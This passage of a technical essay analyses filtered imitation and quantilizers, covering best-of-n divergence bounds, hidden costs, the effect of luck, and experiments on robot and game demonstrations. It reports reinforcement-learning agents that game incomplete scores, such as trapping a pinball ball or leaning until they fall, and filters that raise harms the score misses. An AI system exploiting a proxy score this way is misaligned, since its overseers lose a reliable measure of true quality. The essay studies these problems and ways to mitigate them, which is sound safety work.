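| Best 100 of 1,000 | 2.303 | 2.22 (approximate) |
| Exact top-10% cut | no batch | 2.303 (exact) |

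The approximation is meant for large k, but even at k = 1 it gives 1.45, close to the exact 1.403. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so a hundred times as many recordings reduce it to a tenth. For the workshop team it is about 0.09 nats, so using log 10 for both measurements would introduce little error.

How the team groups its recordings matters more. Suppose it shuffles the 1,000 recordings into 100 groups of ten and keeps the fastest from each group. It still has 100 recordings and a tenfold limit on expected cost, but the divergence from P is 1.403 nats instead of 2.22. However, the mean speed drops to 1.539 SD, compared with about 1.75 for the fastest 100 overall, because the team keeps only one recording per group, even when a group contains several from the top tenth.

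### An equality that was an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues list six papers on language models, the earliest from 2020, that give log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n, and prove that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that u is continuous. That assumption is false for a model with finitely many possible responses, because each response takes up an interval of u as wide as its probability.

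Suppose a response covers the interval from a to b, so that its probability under P is b − a. Best-of-n returns it when all n draws fall below b and not all of them fall below a, which has probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Its density ratio is therefore

$$\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a}$$

This is the average of nuⁿ⁻¹ over the interval. The log-sum inequality implies that replacing a varying ratio with its average can only lower the KL divergence, and wider intervals lower it more.

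Their example has two equally likely outcomes, one preferred to the other. Best-of-n returns the worse outcome only if all n draws do, with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence is

$$\log 2-h\!\left(\frac1{2^n}\right),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

It never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, because even certainty of the better outcome only doubles that outcome's probability. The formula keeps growing:

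| n | True divergence (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

More generally, if the best possible outcome has probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) once n is much larger than 1/ε. The gap between the formula and the true divergence then grows without limit, roughly as log(nε). The divergence can rise unevenly before it levels off. In one of their examples, four outcomes share almost all the probability and a fifth, the best, has probability 1 in 10,000. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best outcome, and the divergence is about 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. The divergence stays near 1.41 until n approaches 10,000 and the best outcome starts to appear, then climbs towards log 10,000 = 9.21.

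In the other direction, Beirami and colleagues bound the gap. If no outcome has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most

$$2n(n-1)\,\delta$$

With n = 10 and δ = one in a million, the bound on the gap is 0.00018 nats. With n = 1,000 and the same δ, it is 2.0 nats, which guarantees little, although the real gap may be far smaller. Gui and colleagues defend the formula for language models on the same grounds, that any particular long response is very improbable. Short factual answers are an exception. When Beirami and colleagues tested the language model Gemma 9B, the formula clearly overestimated the divergence for "What is the capital of France?" even at n around 20. They chose such prompts deliberately, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

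Recordings of a robot arm almost never repeat, which makes δ practically zero and seems to rescue the formula for the workshop. It does so only if the scores don't tie. The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that every outcome has its own score, which they describe as fairly non-restrictive. A pass-or-fail score violates it badly. If 30% of attempts pass, a batch of ten contains no pass with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. With ties broken at random, best-of-10 therefore returns a pass 97.2% of the time:

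$$0.972\log\frac{0.972}{0.3}+0.028\log\frac{0.028}{0.7}=1.051$$

The formula gives 1.403 nats, so the gap is 0.351 nats even though no recording has appreciable probability. Breaking the ties by an informative file name can raise the divergence back to 1.403 nats, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The correction is mostly favourable to published results. Researchers often plot a method's reward against its KL divergence. If they used the formula to calculate the divergence for best-of-n, the value they plotted was at least as large as the true one.

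Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate to replace the formula. It uses ε, now the probability under P of the response that best-of-n returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}n\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

For the two-outcome example with n = 10 and ε = 0.5, this estimate is 0.687 nats, and the true divergence is 0.685. They conjecture that the estimate is never below the true divergence on average. This held in tens of thousands of random trials, but they haven't proved it. The estimate suits language models, whose response probabilities can be computed. The workshop team has no such probability for a recording of a human operator.

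### Mroueh's bounds at other orders

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same upper bound and allows tied scores and infinitely many outcomes. Mroueh writes the score as a non-decreasing function of a random number from the standard exponential distribution. Because the function preserves order, the best of n scores is the same function of the largest of n such numbers. Applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence of the best of n scores from a single score is at most that of the largest of n exponential numbers from a single one, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

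Mroueh gets from scores back to responses by assuming that responses with a given score occur in the same proportions under best-of-n as under P. Random tie-breaking satisfies this assumption. His conditions for equality are that each response has its own score and that the score distribution is continuous, with no jumps or gaps.

The same argument works for the Rényi divergence of any order α other than 1:

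$$D_\alpha(R\,\|\,P)\le\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$$

As α approaches 1, the right-hand side becomes log n − (n − 1)/n. To see what happens at infinite order, split the logarithm:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log n-\frac{\log\big(\alpha(n-1)+1\big)}{\alpha-1}$$

As α grows, α/(α − 1) tends to 1, and the second term tends to zero because a logarithm grows more slowly than α − 1. The bound therefore tends to log n, the logarithm of the largest density ratio, n, found above.

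With continuous scores these bounds are exact, and for n = 10 they give:

| Divergence from P | Best of 10 (nats) | Exact top-10% cut (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 1.403 | 2.303 |
| Order 2 | 1.661 | 2.303 |
| Order 10 | 2.057 | 2.303 |
| Order 100 | 2.257 | 2.303 |
| Infinite order (max-divergence) | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Reverse KL, KL(P‖R) | 6.697 | Infinite |

Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of only 1.403 because most of its winners have a ratio well below 10. But a hidden flaw found only in the very best attempts still becomes almost ten times as common, which is more than a factor of e^1.403, or about 4.1.

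The reverse divergence for best-of-n is finite, at n − 1 − log n, because even a slow attempt is sometimes selected when the other n − 1 are slower.

Mroueh also uses the KL bound to derive an upper limit on the gain in score. For the best of 10 with normal scores, this limit is √(2 × 1.403) = 1.675 SD, down from the earlier limit of 2.146 SD and much closer to the true gain of 1.539 SD.

### Smoothed best-of-n

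Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring draw, even if it barely beats the runner-up and the score is unreliable. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses a softer version that other researchers had introduced. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βr), where r is the response's score. The paper uses percentile scores, so r lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 all N responses are equally likely to be picked, so R equals P. As β grows, the method approaches plain best-of-n.

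They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)\le\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

A short argument shows that the fraction inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio. A response's weight is at most e^β, and each of the other N − 1 weights is at least 1, so the chance of picking it is at most e^β/(e^β + N − 1). Multiplying by the N places it could occupy in the batch gives the fraction. Smoothing therefore limits hidden costs as well as KL divergence:

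| β, with N = 10 | Limit on the rise in expected cost | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 0.841 |
| 2 | 4.5 times | 1.506 |
| 5 | 9.4 times | 2.244 |
| Infinite (plain best-of-10) | 10 times | 2.303 |

It is a loose bound on KL divergence. At β = 2 it already exceeds the 1.403 nats of plain best-of-10, and for infinite β it gives log N, which Aminian and colleagues acknowledge is weaker than the earlier result.

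They mainly study what happens when the score is a poor stand-in for true quality. They give an upper bound on the regret, which is how far the true quality of the chosen responses falls short of the best possible. For plain best-of-n, the bound depends on the score's largest error on any response. For the smoothed version, it depends on an average of the errors that is less sensitive to the largest one, plus a term that shrinks as β grows. Some intermediate β can give a smaller bound than plain best-of-n if the worst error is much larger than the typical one, but plain best-of-n has the smaller bound if the score is perfect. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee better performance, so the bounds alone aren't enough to choose between the methods.

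In their experiment, the small language model Olmo 2 1B answered prompts from a dataset designed to provoke harmful responses. A reward model scored up to 256 responses per prompt, and another language model judged how harmless the chosen responses were. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n became worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the damage. But all the plotted harmlessness scores with the weak reward model lay roughly between 0.48 and 0.52, whereas those with a strong one ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. The quality of the reward model made far more difference here than the smoothing.

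## Mixed tasks and lucky outcomes: the divergence of the imitating policy

The divergences so far compare whole recordings. A recording includes things the operator didn't choose, such as which task came up, where the box lay and whether the gripper slipped. The learner copies only what the operator does in each situation. When the learner is deployed, tasks come up in their original proportions and chance events are drawn anew. So log(1/q) is the divergence for the kept recordings, and the learner's divergence from the operators can be much larger or smaller.

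The chain rule for KL divergence separates the parts. Let z be the situation, meaning everything the learner can observe before it acts. Let a be the action, and let ℓ be the luck, meaning whatever happens afterwards that z and a don't settle. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(R_z\,\|\,P_z)+\mathbb E_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(R_{a|z}\,\|\,P_{a|z})\big]+\mathbb E_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(R_{\ell|z,a}\,\|\,P_{\ell|z,a})\big]$$

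The imitating policy takes its actions from R, but its situations and luck come from P. The first and third terms therefore vanish, and its divergence is

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(R_{a|z}\,\|\,P_{a|z})\big]$$

This is the middle term, averaged over the original situations instead of the kept ones. The two averages can differ a lot, because a filter tends to keep few recordings of the situations where it changes behaviour most.

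### Two tasks and one filter

Suppose half of the recordings show an easy task, putting the box on a low shelf, and half show a hard one, putting it on a high shelf. Operators pass 90% of attempts at the low shelf and 10% at the high shelf, and the action alone settles whether an attempt passes. The team keeps every pass. That is half the pile, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Nine in ten of the kept recordings show the low shelf, and the chain rule splits the total into a shift between tasks and a change within them:

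$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368,\qquad 0.9\log\frac1{0.9}+0.1\log\frac1{0.1}=0.325$$

The learner still gets half of its work at the high shelf, so for its own divergence the two tasks count equally:

$$0.5\log\frac1{0.9}+0.5\log\frac1{0.1}=1.204$$

Hidden costs can also rise more in the learner's attempts than in the kept recordings. The average of any cost over the kept recordings is at most double its average over all attempts, but at the high shelf the learner makes every passing action ten times as likely. Suppose one high-shelf attempt in 1,000 passes by swinging the arm over the second person's head. Such swings make up 1 in 2,000 of all attempts, 1 in 1,000 of the kept recordings and 1 in 200 of the learner's attempts. A team that estimated the learner's rate from the kept recordings would underestimate it by a factor of five.

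When actions determine the outcome, the learner's divergence is the average of log(1/w) over tasks, where w is a task's pass rate. The kept recordings have a divergence of log(1/w̄), where w̄ is the average pass rate. Because log(1/w) is convex, the learner's divergence is at least as large as that of the recordings, and the two are equal only if every task has the same pass rate.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies learners that copy the actions in successful recordings. He writes that the situations in those recordings match the ones the learner later meets when the environment is deterministic, as when a language model writes text. This is true for a single prompt. With a mix of prompts, however, the prompt itself is drawn at random, and the filter reweights that draw. In the two-shelf example, the low shelf makes up 90% of the successes but only 50%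 of the learner's work, even though nothing random happens after the task is set.

### Luck the learner can see, and luck it can't

Luck can also make the learner's divergence much smaller than log(1/q). Russo gives an example with two equally common actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Keeping only the successes again discards half of the recordings, so log(1/q) is 0.693 nats. But the two actions make up 49.5% and 50.5% of the kept recordings, so the learner's divergence is only 0.00005 nats and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Nearly all of the 0.693 nats comes from luck, which Russo writes that an imitator "cannot re-create".

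If the learner can see the luck before it acts, the result may be reversed. Suppose that in one attempt in ten, the box lies where any grip works. In the other nine, the only action that works is shoving the box along the bench towards the second person, which operators do one time in 1,000, wherever the box lies. The overall success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, so keeping only the successes gives a divergence of log(1/0.1009) = 2.294 nats. Of this, 2.232 nats comes from the shift towards lucky starts, which make up 99.1% of the kept recordings, and only 0.062 nats comes from a change in actions.

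In a lucky start, the learner acts like the operators. In an unlucky one, every success it has to copy is a shove, so it always shoves. Unlucky starts make up nine tenths of its work, and its divergence is

$$0.1\times0+0.9\log\frac1{0.001}=6.217$$

Shoving becomes 1,000 times as likely in unlucky starts and about 900 times as likely overall. In the kept recordings, it is only 9.9 times as common as before.

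If the learner cannot see where the box is, it learns from the same recordings to shove 0.99% of the time in every start. Its success rate barely improves, from 10.1% to 10.9%, and its divergence is tiny.

| Example | KL of the kept recordings (nats) | KL of the imitating policy (nats) | Largest rise in any action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high shelf | 0.693 | 1.204 | 10 times |
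| Russo's two actions | 0.693 | 0.00005 | 1.01 times |
| Lucky start, visible | 2.294 | 6.217 | 1,000 times |
| Lucky start, hidden | 2.294 | 0.014 | 9.9 times |

One formula covers all four rows. Write W(z) for the base distribution's pass rate in situation z, and W(z, a) for its pass rate after action a in that situation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{R(a\mid z)}{P(a\mid z)}=\frac{W(z,a)}{W(z)}\le\frac1{W(z)}$$

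*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for a learner that copies the top fraction of recordings by score. The formula replaces the overall fraction q in Taylor's limit on cost with the pass rate W(z) in each situation z. For a single decision, the learner's expected cost in situation z is at most 1/W(z) times the operators' cost there. A team that knows only q therefore doesn't know its limit, because some situation may have a pass rate far below q. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a learner that aims at one exact score, with probability densities in place of pass rates.

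The lucky start also bears on Russo's claim that exact success conditioning cannot "induce dangerous distribution shift". He proves that the success rate never falls, and here it rises from 10% to 100%. His theorem doesn't cover harms that the success label misses, such as the second person's injuries. He measures the change in policy by χ² divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the base distribution, and averages it over the situations in successful recordings. For the lucky start this average is 8.9, which equals the relative improvement, (1 − 0.1009)/0.1009, as one of his identities requires. The average over the original starts is 899. Russo recommends the average over successful recordings as an easy-to-compute forecast of improvement, and it should work well for that, but the team needs the average over the original starts to assess hidden harms.

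The figure of 6.217 nats assumes unlimited data and a learner that copies it exactly. A batch of 1,000 attempts contains about 100 successes from lucky starts and an average of 0.9 successful shoves from unlucky starts. About 41% of batches contain no successful shoves from unlucky starts. A real learner trained on one of those batches must generalise from lucky starts to unlucky ones, and it may well keep using ordinary grips.

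### When a high score picks the wrong action

When scores are graded, the filter can favour an action that usually fails, whereas in the lucky start it favours one that works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action and a gamble. If the safe action always scores 0.9, and the gamble scores 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, operators who choose each half the time average 0.5. The top 5% of their recordings are exactly the winning gambles. A learner that copies these gambles every time and averages 0.1, although every recording it learned from scored 1.

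Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same problem in learners that train on all the recordings, with the score as an extra input, and are then asked for a high score. In their example there are three equally common actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. Among recordings with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds show the first action and one third show the second. A learner that copies these recordings gets an average reward of 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 = −0.17, and more data doesn't help.

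They also prove that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, such a learner reliably reaches its target exactly when selecting the recordings that hit the target leaves the luck in them unchanged. This means the third term in the chain rule above is zero.

A stricter cutoff can make the learner worse. Russo considers 100 actions with scores between 0 and 1. One action's scores average 0.9 and rarely fall far from that. The other 99 average 0.5, with most of their scores near 0 or 1. At a cutoff of 0.8, the good action passes about 92% of the time and a typical other action about 30%. At 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so the learner chooses the good action less often than before filtering. The cutoff beyond which stricter filtering hurts depends on the number of actions and the spread of their scores, and a team that sees only the top scores cannot find it directly.

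Where there is almost no luck, the danger is limited. For tasks of H steps with a score of at most 1 per step, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the learner's average falls short of the filter's cutoff score by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

Here ε is the largest chance that a step doesn't have its usual result, and α is the lowest pass rate in any situation. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. With α = 0.001 the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Low pass rates in particular situations therefore weaken the guarantees on both performance and divergence cost.

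Real tasks can involve a lot of luck. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) measured it for language-model agents whose tools sometimes fail. Luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training and 44% to 53% after 100 steps, presumably because the agents' own behaviour had become more uniform. For a rough estimate of the effect on a filter, suppose scores are normally distributed and 35% of their variance is luck that the learner can't see. The top 10% of recordings score on average 1.755 SD above the mean, but only 65% of that comes from the actions, so the learner gains 1.14 SD.

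### Ranking within tasks and by expected outcome

For mixed tasks, the simplest fix is to rank each recording only against others of the same task and keep the top fraction q from each task. This leaves the task mix unchanged. If no scores tie and the actions determine the scores, the density ratio for kept recordings is 1/q within every task, so the kept recordings and the learner both have a divergence of exactly log(1/q).

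Keeping the better half of each task gives up some performance. In the shelf example, the high-shelf half contains every pass, plus enough failures to fill it. Passes there become twice as likely instead of ten times, and the learner passes 20% of high-shelf attempts. Making it pass every time means accepting the tenfold limit. Duplicating the high-shelf passes to restore an even mix of tasks doesn't change how the learner acts in either task. It only raises the divergence of the training data to the learner's own 1.204 nats.

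To rank recordings within tasks, the team also has to know which recordings share a task. Start positions vary continuously, so no two recordings have exactly the same one. Coarse groups of similar starts still mix easy and hard ones, while fine groups contain too few recordings to rank.

For luck, the repair is to rank actions by their expected outcome instead of the outcome they happened to have. A quantilizer does this by definition. In a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one reader treats the two rankings as equivalent and argues that recorded rewards make a quantilizer trivial to build, by conditioning on a reward in the top 5%. That works when actions settle the reward. In the safe-or-gamble example, it produces the worst policy available:

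| What the learner copies | Share of safe actions | Learner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 50% | 0.50 |
| Top 5% by realized score | 0% | 0.10 |
| Recordings kept with a probability equal to their score | 90% | 0.82 |
| Top 5% by expected score | 100% | 0.90 |

The third row is a method from Russo's paper. The team scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each recording a success at random, with a probability equal to its score. An action's success rate is then its expected score, so his theorem applies and the learner's average can't fall. The team doesn't need to estimate any action's expected score, but if all actions have similar averages, the learner hardly changes, as with Russo's two actions.

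In a lucky-start task, a quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 in each situation makes shoving at most ten times as likely as it is in the demonstrations. It therefore shoves in 1% of unlucky starts and succeeds in about 10.9% of attempts overall, while the learner that copies all the successes succeeds in 100%.

Long recordings rarely repeat, so the team has to estimate expected outcomes from different attempts. Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which sorts recordings into groups and labels each recording with its group's average score. A neural network forms the groups, and its training penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict the random events in a recording. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, a learner asked for a high realized score won at most 57% of games, while one given ESPER's averages as targets won 81%. Training the first learner on all 5 million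 frames of play instead of 5% of them didn't help. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment. Paster and colleagues also warn that its training can be sensitive to settings and that the same data allow many groupings.

Rare actions are the hardest to estimate. If operators shove one time in 1,000, the team may have only one recording of a shove, and the estimated average is then just that recording's outcome. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that recordings with only a total score can be converted into recordings with a score for each step, but the conversion adds error. This error grows with how much more often a new policy takes particular actions in particular situations than the recordings do. The paper also finds that the expected outcome after an action can be a poor score for a single step. An action's advantage, which is its expected outcome minus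 the average for the situation, is safe to use. This fits the shelf example, where the expected outcome at the low shelf is high almost regardless of what the operator does.

If the team can replay the same random events, it can compare attempts under identical luck. *Luck Is Not Skill* tested such paired attempts against independent ones in reinforcement learning. The average gain in the area under the learning curve was 0.037, above the study's preset threshold of 0.03. But the study had also required a gain in every run, and one of the three runs changed by −0.002. In a second setting the gain was only 0.003, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.033. Pairing seems sensible in principle, but these results are weak evidence that it improves learning.

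### Many decisions in a row

An attempt usually involves many decisions, and the team can filter whole attempts or single steps. If an attempt consists of T independent steps and the team keeps the top q fraction at each step, the density ratios multiply. The divergence is then T log(1/q), and the expected cost can rise by at most a factor of (1/q)^T.

Suppose an attempt has ten movements with independent, normally distributed speeds of equal variance, and its score is their sum.

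| What the team filters | Share kept | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise in any expected cost | Gain in total speed (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts | 10% | 2.303 | 10 times | 1.755 |
| Each movement | 79.4% | 2.303 | 10 times | 1.133 |
| Each movement | 10% | 23.03 | 10 billion times | 5.550 |
| Whole attempts | 1 in 26 million | 17.1 | 26 million times | 5.550 |

For a given limit on divergence, filtering whole attempts gains more speed because it keeps attempts that are fast overall, without requiring every movement to clear its own cutoff. But large gains would take an impossible number of recordings. To match what the top tenth of each movement achieves, the team would need to record tens of millions of attempts for each one it kept. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task without any luck where the need for so many recordings is unavoidable. Every target score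 that leads the learner to prefer the better opening move appears in at most one in 10^(H/2) recordings, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is one in 10 billion.

The factor of 10 billion applies to harms that depend on the combination of movements. If a harm occurs only when all ten movements are in their fastest tenth, its chance is one in 10 billion for the operators and 100% after filtering each movement. If instead each movement has its own chance of causing damage, and no movement affects the next, the filter multiplies the expected damage from each movement, and therefore the total, by at most ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* builds on this second case. It treats the unknown damage as a penalty within the reward and extends quantilizing from repeated games with independent damage to tasks in which each action affects later situations. The resulting policy can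 always be chosen to depend only on the current situation.

Luck can make a filter on whole attempts behave like a filter on every step. For a learner that copies successful attempts, the density ratios of the successive actions multiply to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{W(z_t,a_t)}{W(z_t)}$$

Without luck, each action leads to one known situation, so W(z_t, a_t) equals W(z_{t+1}). Each numerator then cancels the next denominator, and the product for a successful attempt reduces to 1/W(z₁), the limit for a single decision. If there is bad luck between two steps, the pass rate in the new situation is lower than the rate expected after the action. The terms then no longer cancel, and the learner's next action can add another large factor.

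This grows quickly when three lucky-start tasks come in a row and all must succeed. The operators succeed at all three with probability 0.1009³, about 1 in 973, so the kept recordings have a divergence of 6.88 nats and a cost limit of 973. The learner's divergence is 18.65 nats. In 73% of its attempts, it meets three unlucky starts and shoves the box every time. The learner is one billion times as likely as the operators to do this from the same three starts.

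## Filtered imitation in experiments

So far we have assumed that the learner reproduces its training distribution exactly. A real learner fits a model to a limited number of demonstrations, so it can make errors that the divergence of the kept distribution doesn't measure.

Carey's experiments are the closest to the theory. He ranked human demonstrations of three computer games by a deliberately incomplete score, trained learners on the top fraction, and measured their performance by the standard he actually cared about.

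| Task | Score used for ranking | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | 901 |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

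Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours. Their separate counts, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total. The pinball games come from a public dataset.

The paper is also inconsistent about q. The text gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, while the caption of the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, because the discussion of the results refers to q = 0.01. In nats and in demonstrations kept (rounded), the values are:

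| q | log(1/q) in nats | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 450 | 1,918 | 190 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 225 | 959 | 95 |
| 0.125 | 2.079 | 113 | 479 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 90 | 384 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 9 | 38 | 4 |

Carey compared the filtered imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the ranking score. Those agents achieved high ranking scores but had poor true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The filtered imitators had better true performance in all three tasks.

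Only the Hopper learner with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed plain imitation of all the demonstrations. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the filtered imitators did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for the optimiser baselines but not for the imitation baseline.

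The results seem to differ across the three tasks for different reasons. Among the human Hopper players, those who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top 1% by lean were also better demonstrations. In Mountain Car, a smaller q moved the learner further right, as intended, but the score was a poor measure of success because a player who lingers on the right-hand slope can outrank one who finishes quickly. In Video Pinball, the learner's in-game score showed no clear trend as q fell, although the average score of the kept games must rise. The learner didn't pick up whatever made those games better. Luck in the high-scoring games and the small number of games may be part of the explanation.

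Taylor's guarantee covers only Video Pinball, so Carey expected quantilization to do best there. The guarantee is a lower bound on performance and doesn't imply that quantilization will beat imitation, so the disappointing result doesn't contradict it. The bound is also weak at q = 0.01, because a hundredfold limit rules out nothing if the players trapped the ball more than 1% of the time.

### Learning from four games

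Carey gives two reasons why a trained learner may fall short of the guarantee. The learner has only samples from the base distribution, and the guarantee applies to the kept distribution, which the learner only approximates.

The value log(1/q) measures neither error, because it is the same for keeping 4 games out of 380 as for keeping 40,000 out of 3.8 million. Suppose 20% of top pinball games contain a particular rescue shot. There is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four such games all lack it, leaving a learner trained on them with no example of the shot. With 40,000 games, this practically never happens.

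Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, write the trade-off as an approximate formula for the learner's expected error when it trains on k demonstrations of T steps each:

$$\mathcal E(k)\approx\bar\sigma^2(k)+\frac{C\,d}{kT}$$

The first term is how much the kept demonstrations disagree about what to do in the same situation. It falls as the filter removes erratic ones. The second is the estimation error, where d stands for the complexity of the model and C is a constant. Putting k = qN into the second term gives

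$$\frac{C\,d}{kT}=\frac1q\cdot\frac{C\,d}{NT}$$

For a given set of demonstrations, filtering multiplies the estimation error by 1/q, the same factor that limits the rise in expected cost. The divergence determines this factor but not the size of the error, which also depends on N. At q = 0.01, Carey's Hopper and pinball learners have the same nominal divergence, but the Hopper learner had 38 demonstrations and the pinball learner had about four. This difference may explain Hopper's success, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

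Even with unlimited data, a small training error doesn't guarantee that the learner stays close to the demonstrators. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a language model on samples accepted by a checker minimises KL(R‖π), where π is the learner's policy, and warns that the learner can overfit a finite pool of samples. Hidden costs depend instead on how π compares with P. If a learner follows R 99% of the time and otherwise does things no operator ever does, KL(R‖π) is −log 0.99, or 0.010 nats, but KL(π‖P) is infinite and Taylor's limit doesn't apply.

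In Carey's Hopper experiment, the human players could push each joint with a force of −1, 0 or +1. The learner predicted a probability for each force and then applied the average force, which might be 0.3. No player could have made that push, so the learner's KL divergence from the players is formally infinite, even at q = 1. A push of 0.3 may well be harmless in a hopping game, but we can't conclude that from log(1/q).

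### Robot arms with good and mixed demonstrations

In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) tested filtering on a real robot arm. A hand-written program produced the demonstrations. To check that the data were good enough to imitate, they compared learners trained on only the best-scoring demonstrations with learners trained on all of them.

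| Task | Share kept | Recordings kept | log(1/q) in nats | Score, filtered | Score, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 90% | 900 | 0.105 | 0.899 ± 0.037 | 0.924 ± 0.048 |
| Slide a lid | 90% | 657 | 0.105 | 0.659 ± 0.152 | 0.681 ± 0.147 |
| Lift the lid | 90% | 554 | 0.105 | 0.784 ± 0.157 | 0.823 ± 0.177 |
| Pick up and place | 90% | 548 | 0.105 | 0.789 ± 0.204 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |
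| Pick up and place | 70% | 426 | 0.357 | 0.789 ± 0.290 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |
| Pick up and place | 50% | 304 | 0.693 | 0.723 ± 0.217 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |

(The counts match the percentages only if the totals given elsewhere in the paper for lifting and for pick-and-place, 609 and 616, are the wrong way round.)

Filtering lowered the average score in every row. The ± figures are standard deviations over single attempts, usually 12 for each learner and 36 for the main ones. Given those deviations and counts, no gap exceeds two standard errors, so filtering may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

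Filtering could not help much, because about 90% of the demonstrations in the first three tasks already scored above 0.75. The learners trained on all the data also scored below the average demonstration in every task. For sliding the lid, for example, they scored 0.681, while the average demonstration scored 0.819. Their main problem was that they copied the demonstrations inaccurately, which better demonstrations don't fix.

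Kulkarni and colleagues had more mixed human demonstrations and report a large gain. They rank recordings by smoothness, on the theory that skilled movements are smooth, and assume that someone has already removed the failures. One of their two scores, TED, measures how far a recording strays from a smoothed version of itself. The other, SAL, looks for rapid changes in speed. On a real robot that had to push a block, they also trained learners on random subsets of the same size:

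| Demonstrations used, of 200 | log(N/k) in nats | Success, random subset | Success, smoothest by TED | Success, smoothest by SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 150 | 0.288 | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.693 | 59% | 88% | 84% |
| 50 | 1.386 | 52% | 84% | 84% |

The random subsets are the most useful part of this experiment. Random selection adds no divergence, so the fall from 68% to 52% is due to having less data. At 100 demonstrations, having less data lowers the result by 9 points and selecting by TED raises it by 29, which gives the reported gain of 20 points.

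Each filtered learner had only 25 trials, so 68% and 88% are 17 and 22 successes, and chance could produce a gap of that size. The gap between 88% and the random figure of 59% is more convincing, because the random figure averages three learners. In a pick-and-place task, keeping 40 of 80 demonstrations by TED matched the full set's 76%, while keeping 40 by SAL reached 68%. In a simulated two-armed task, training on the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations by SAL raised success from 39% to 55%, but in a simulated assembly task neither score beat the full set's 76%.

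Keeping the smoothest half of the successful demonstrations adds log 2 to the divergence from removing the failures. The hidden harms of a smoothness filter may differ from those of a speed filter. If an operator brakes sharply when the second person steps closer, the recording is less smooth, and the filter could discard it. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that TED may penalise abrupt movements that a task requires.

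### Demonstrations that are mostly bad

Filtering helps most where much of the data is poor. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced percentile behaviour cloning, which copies the top 10%, 25% or 40% of a dataset by total reward. On recordings made while a simulated agent was still learning, the scores were:

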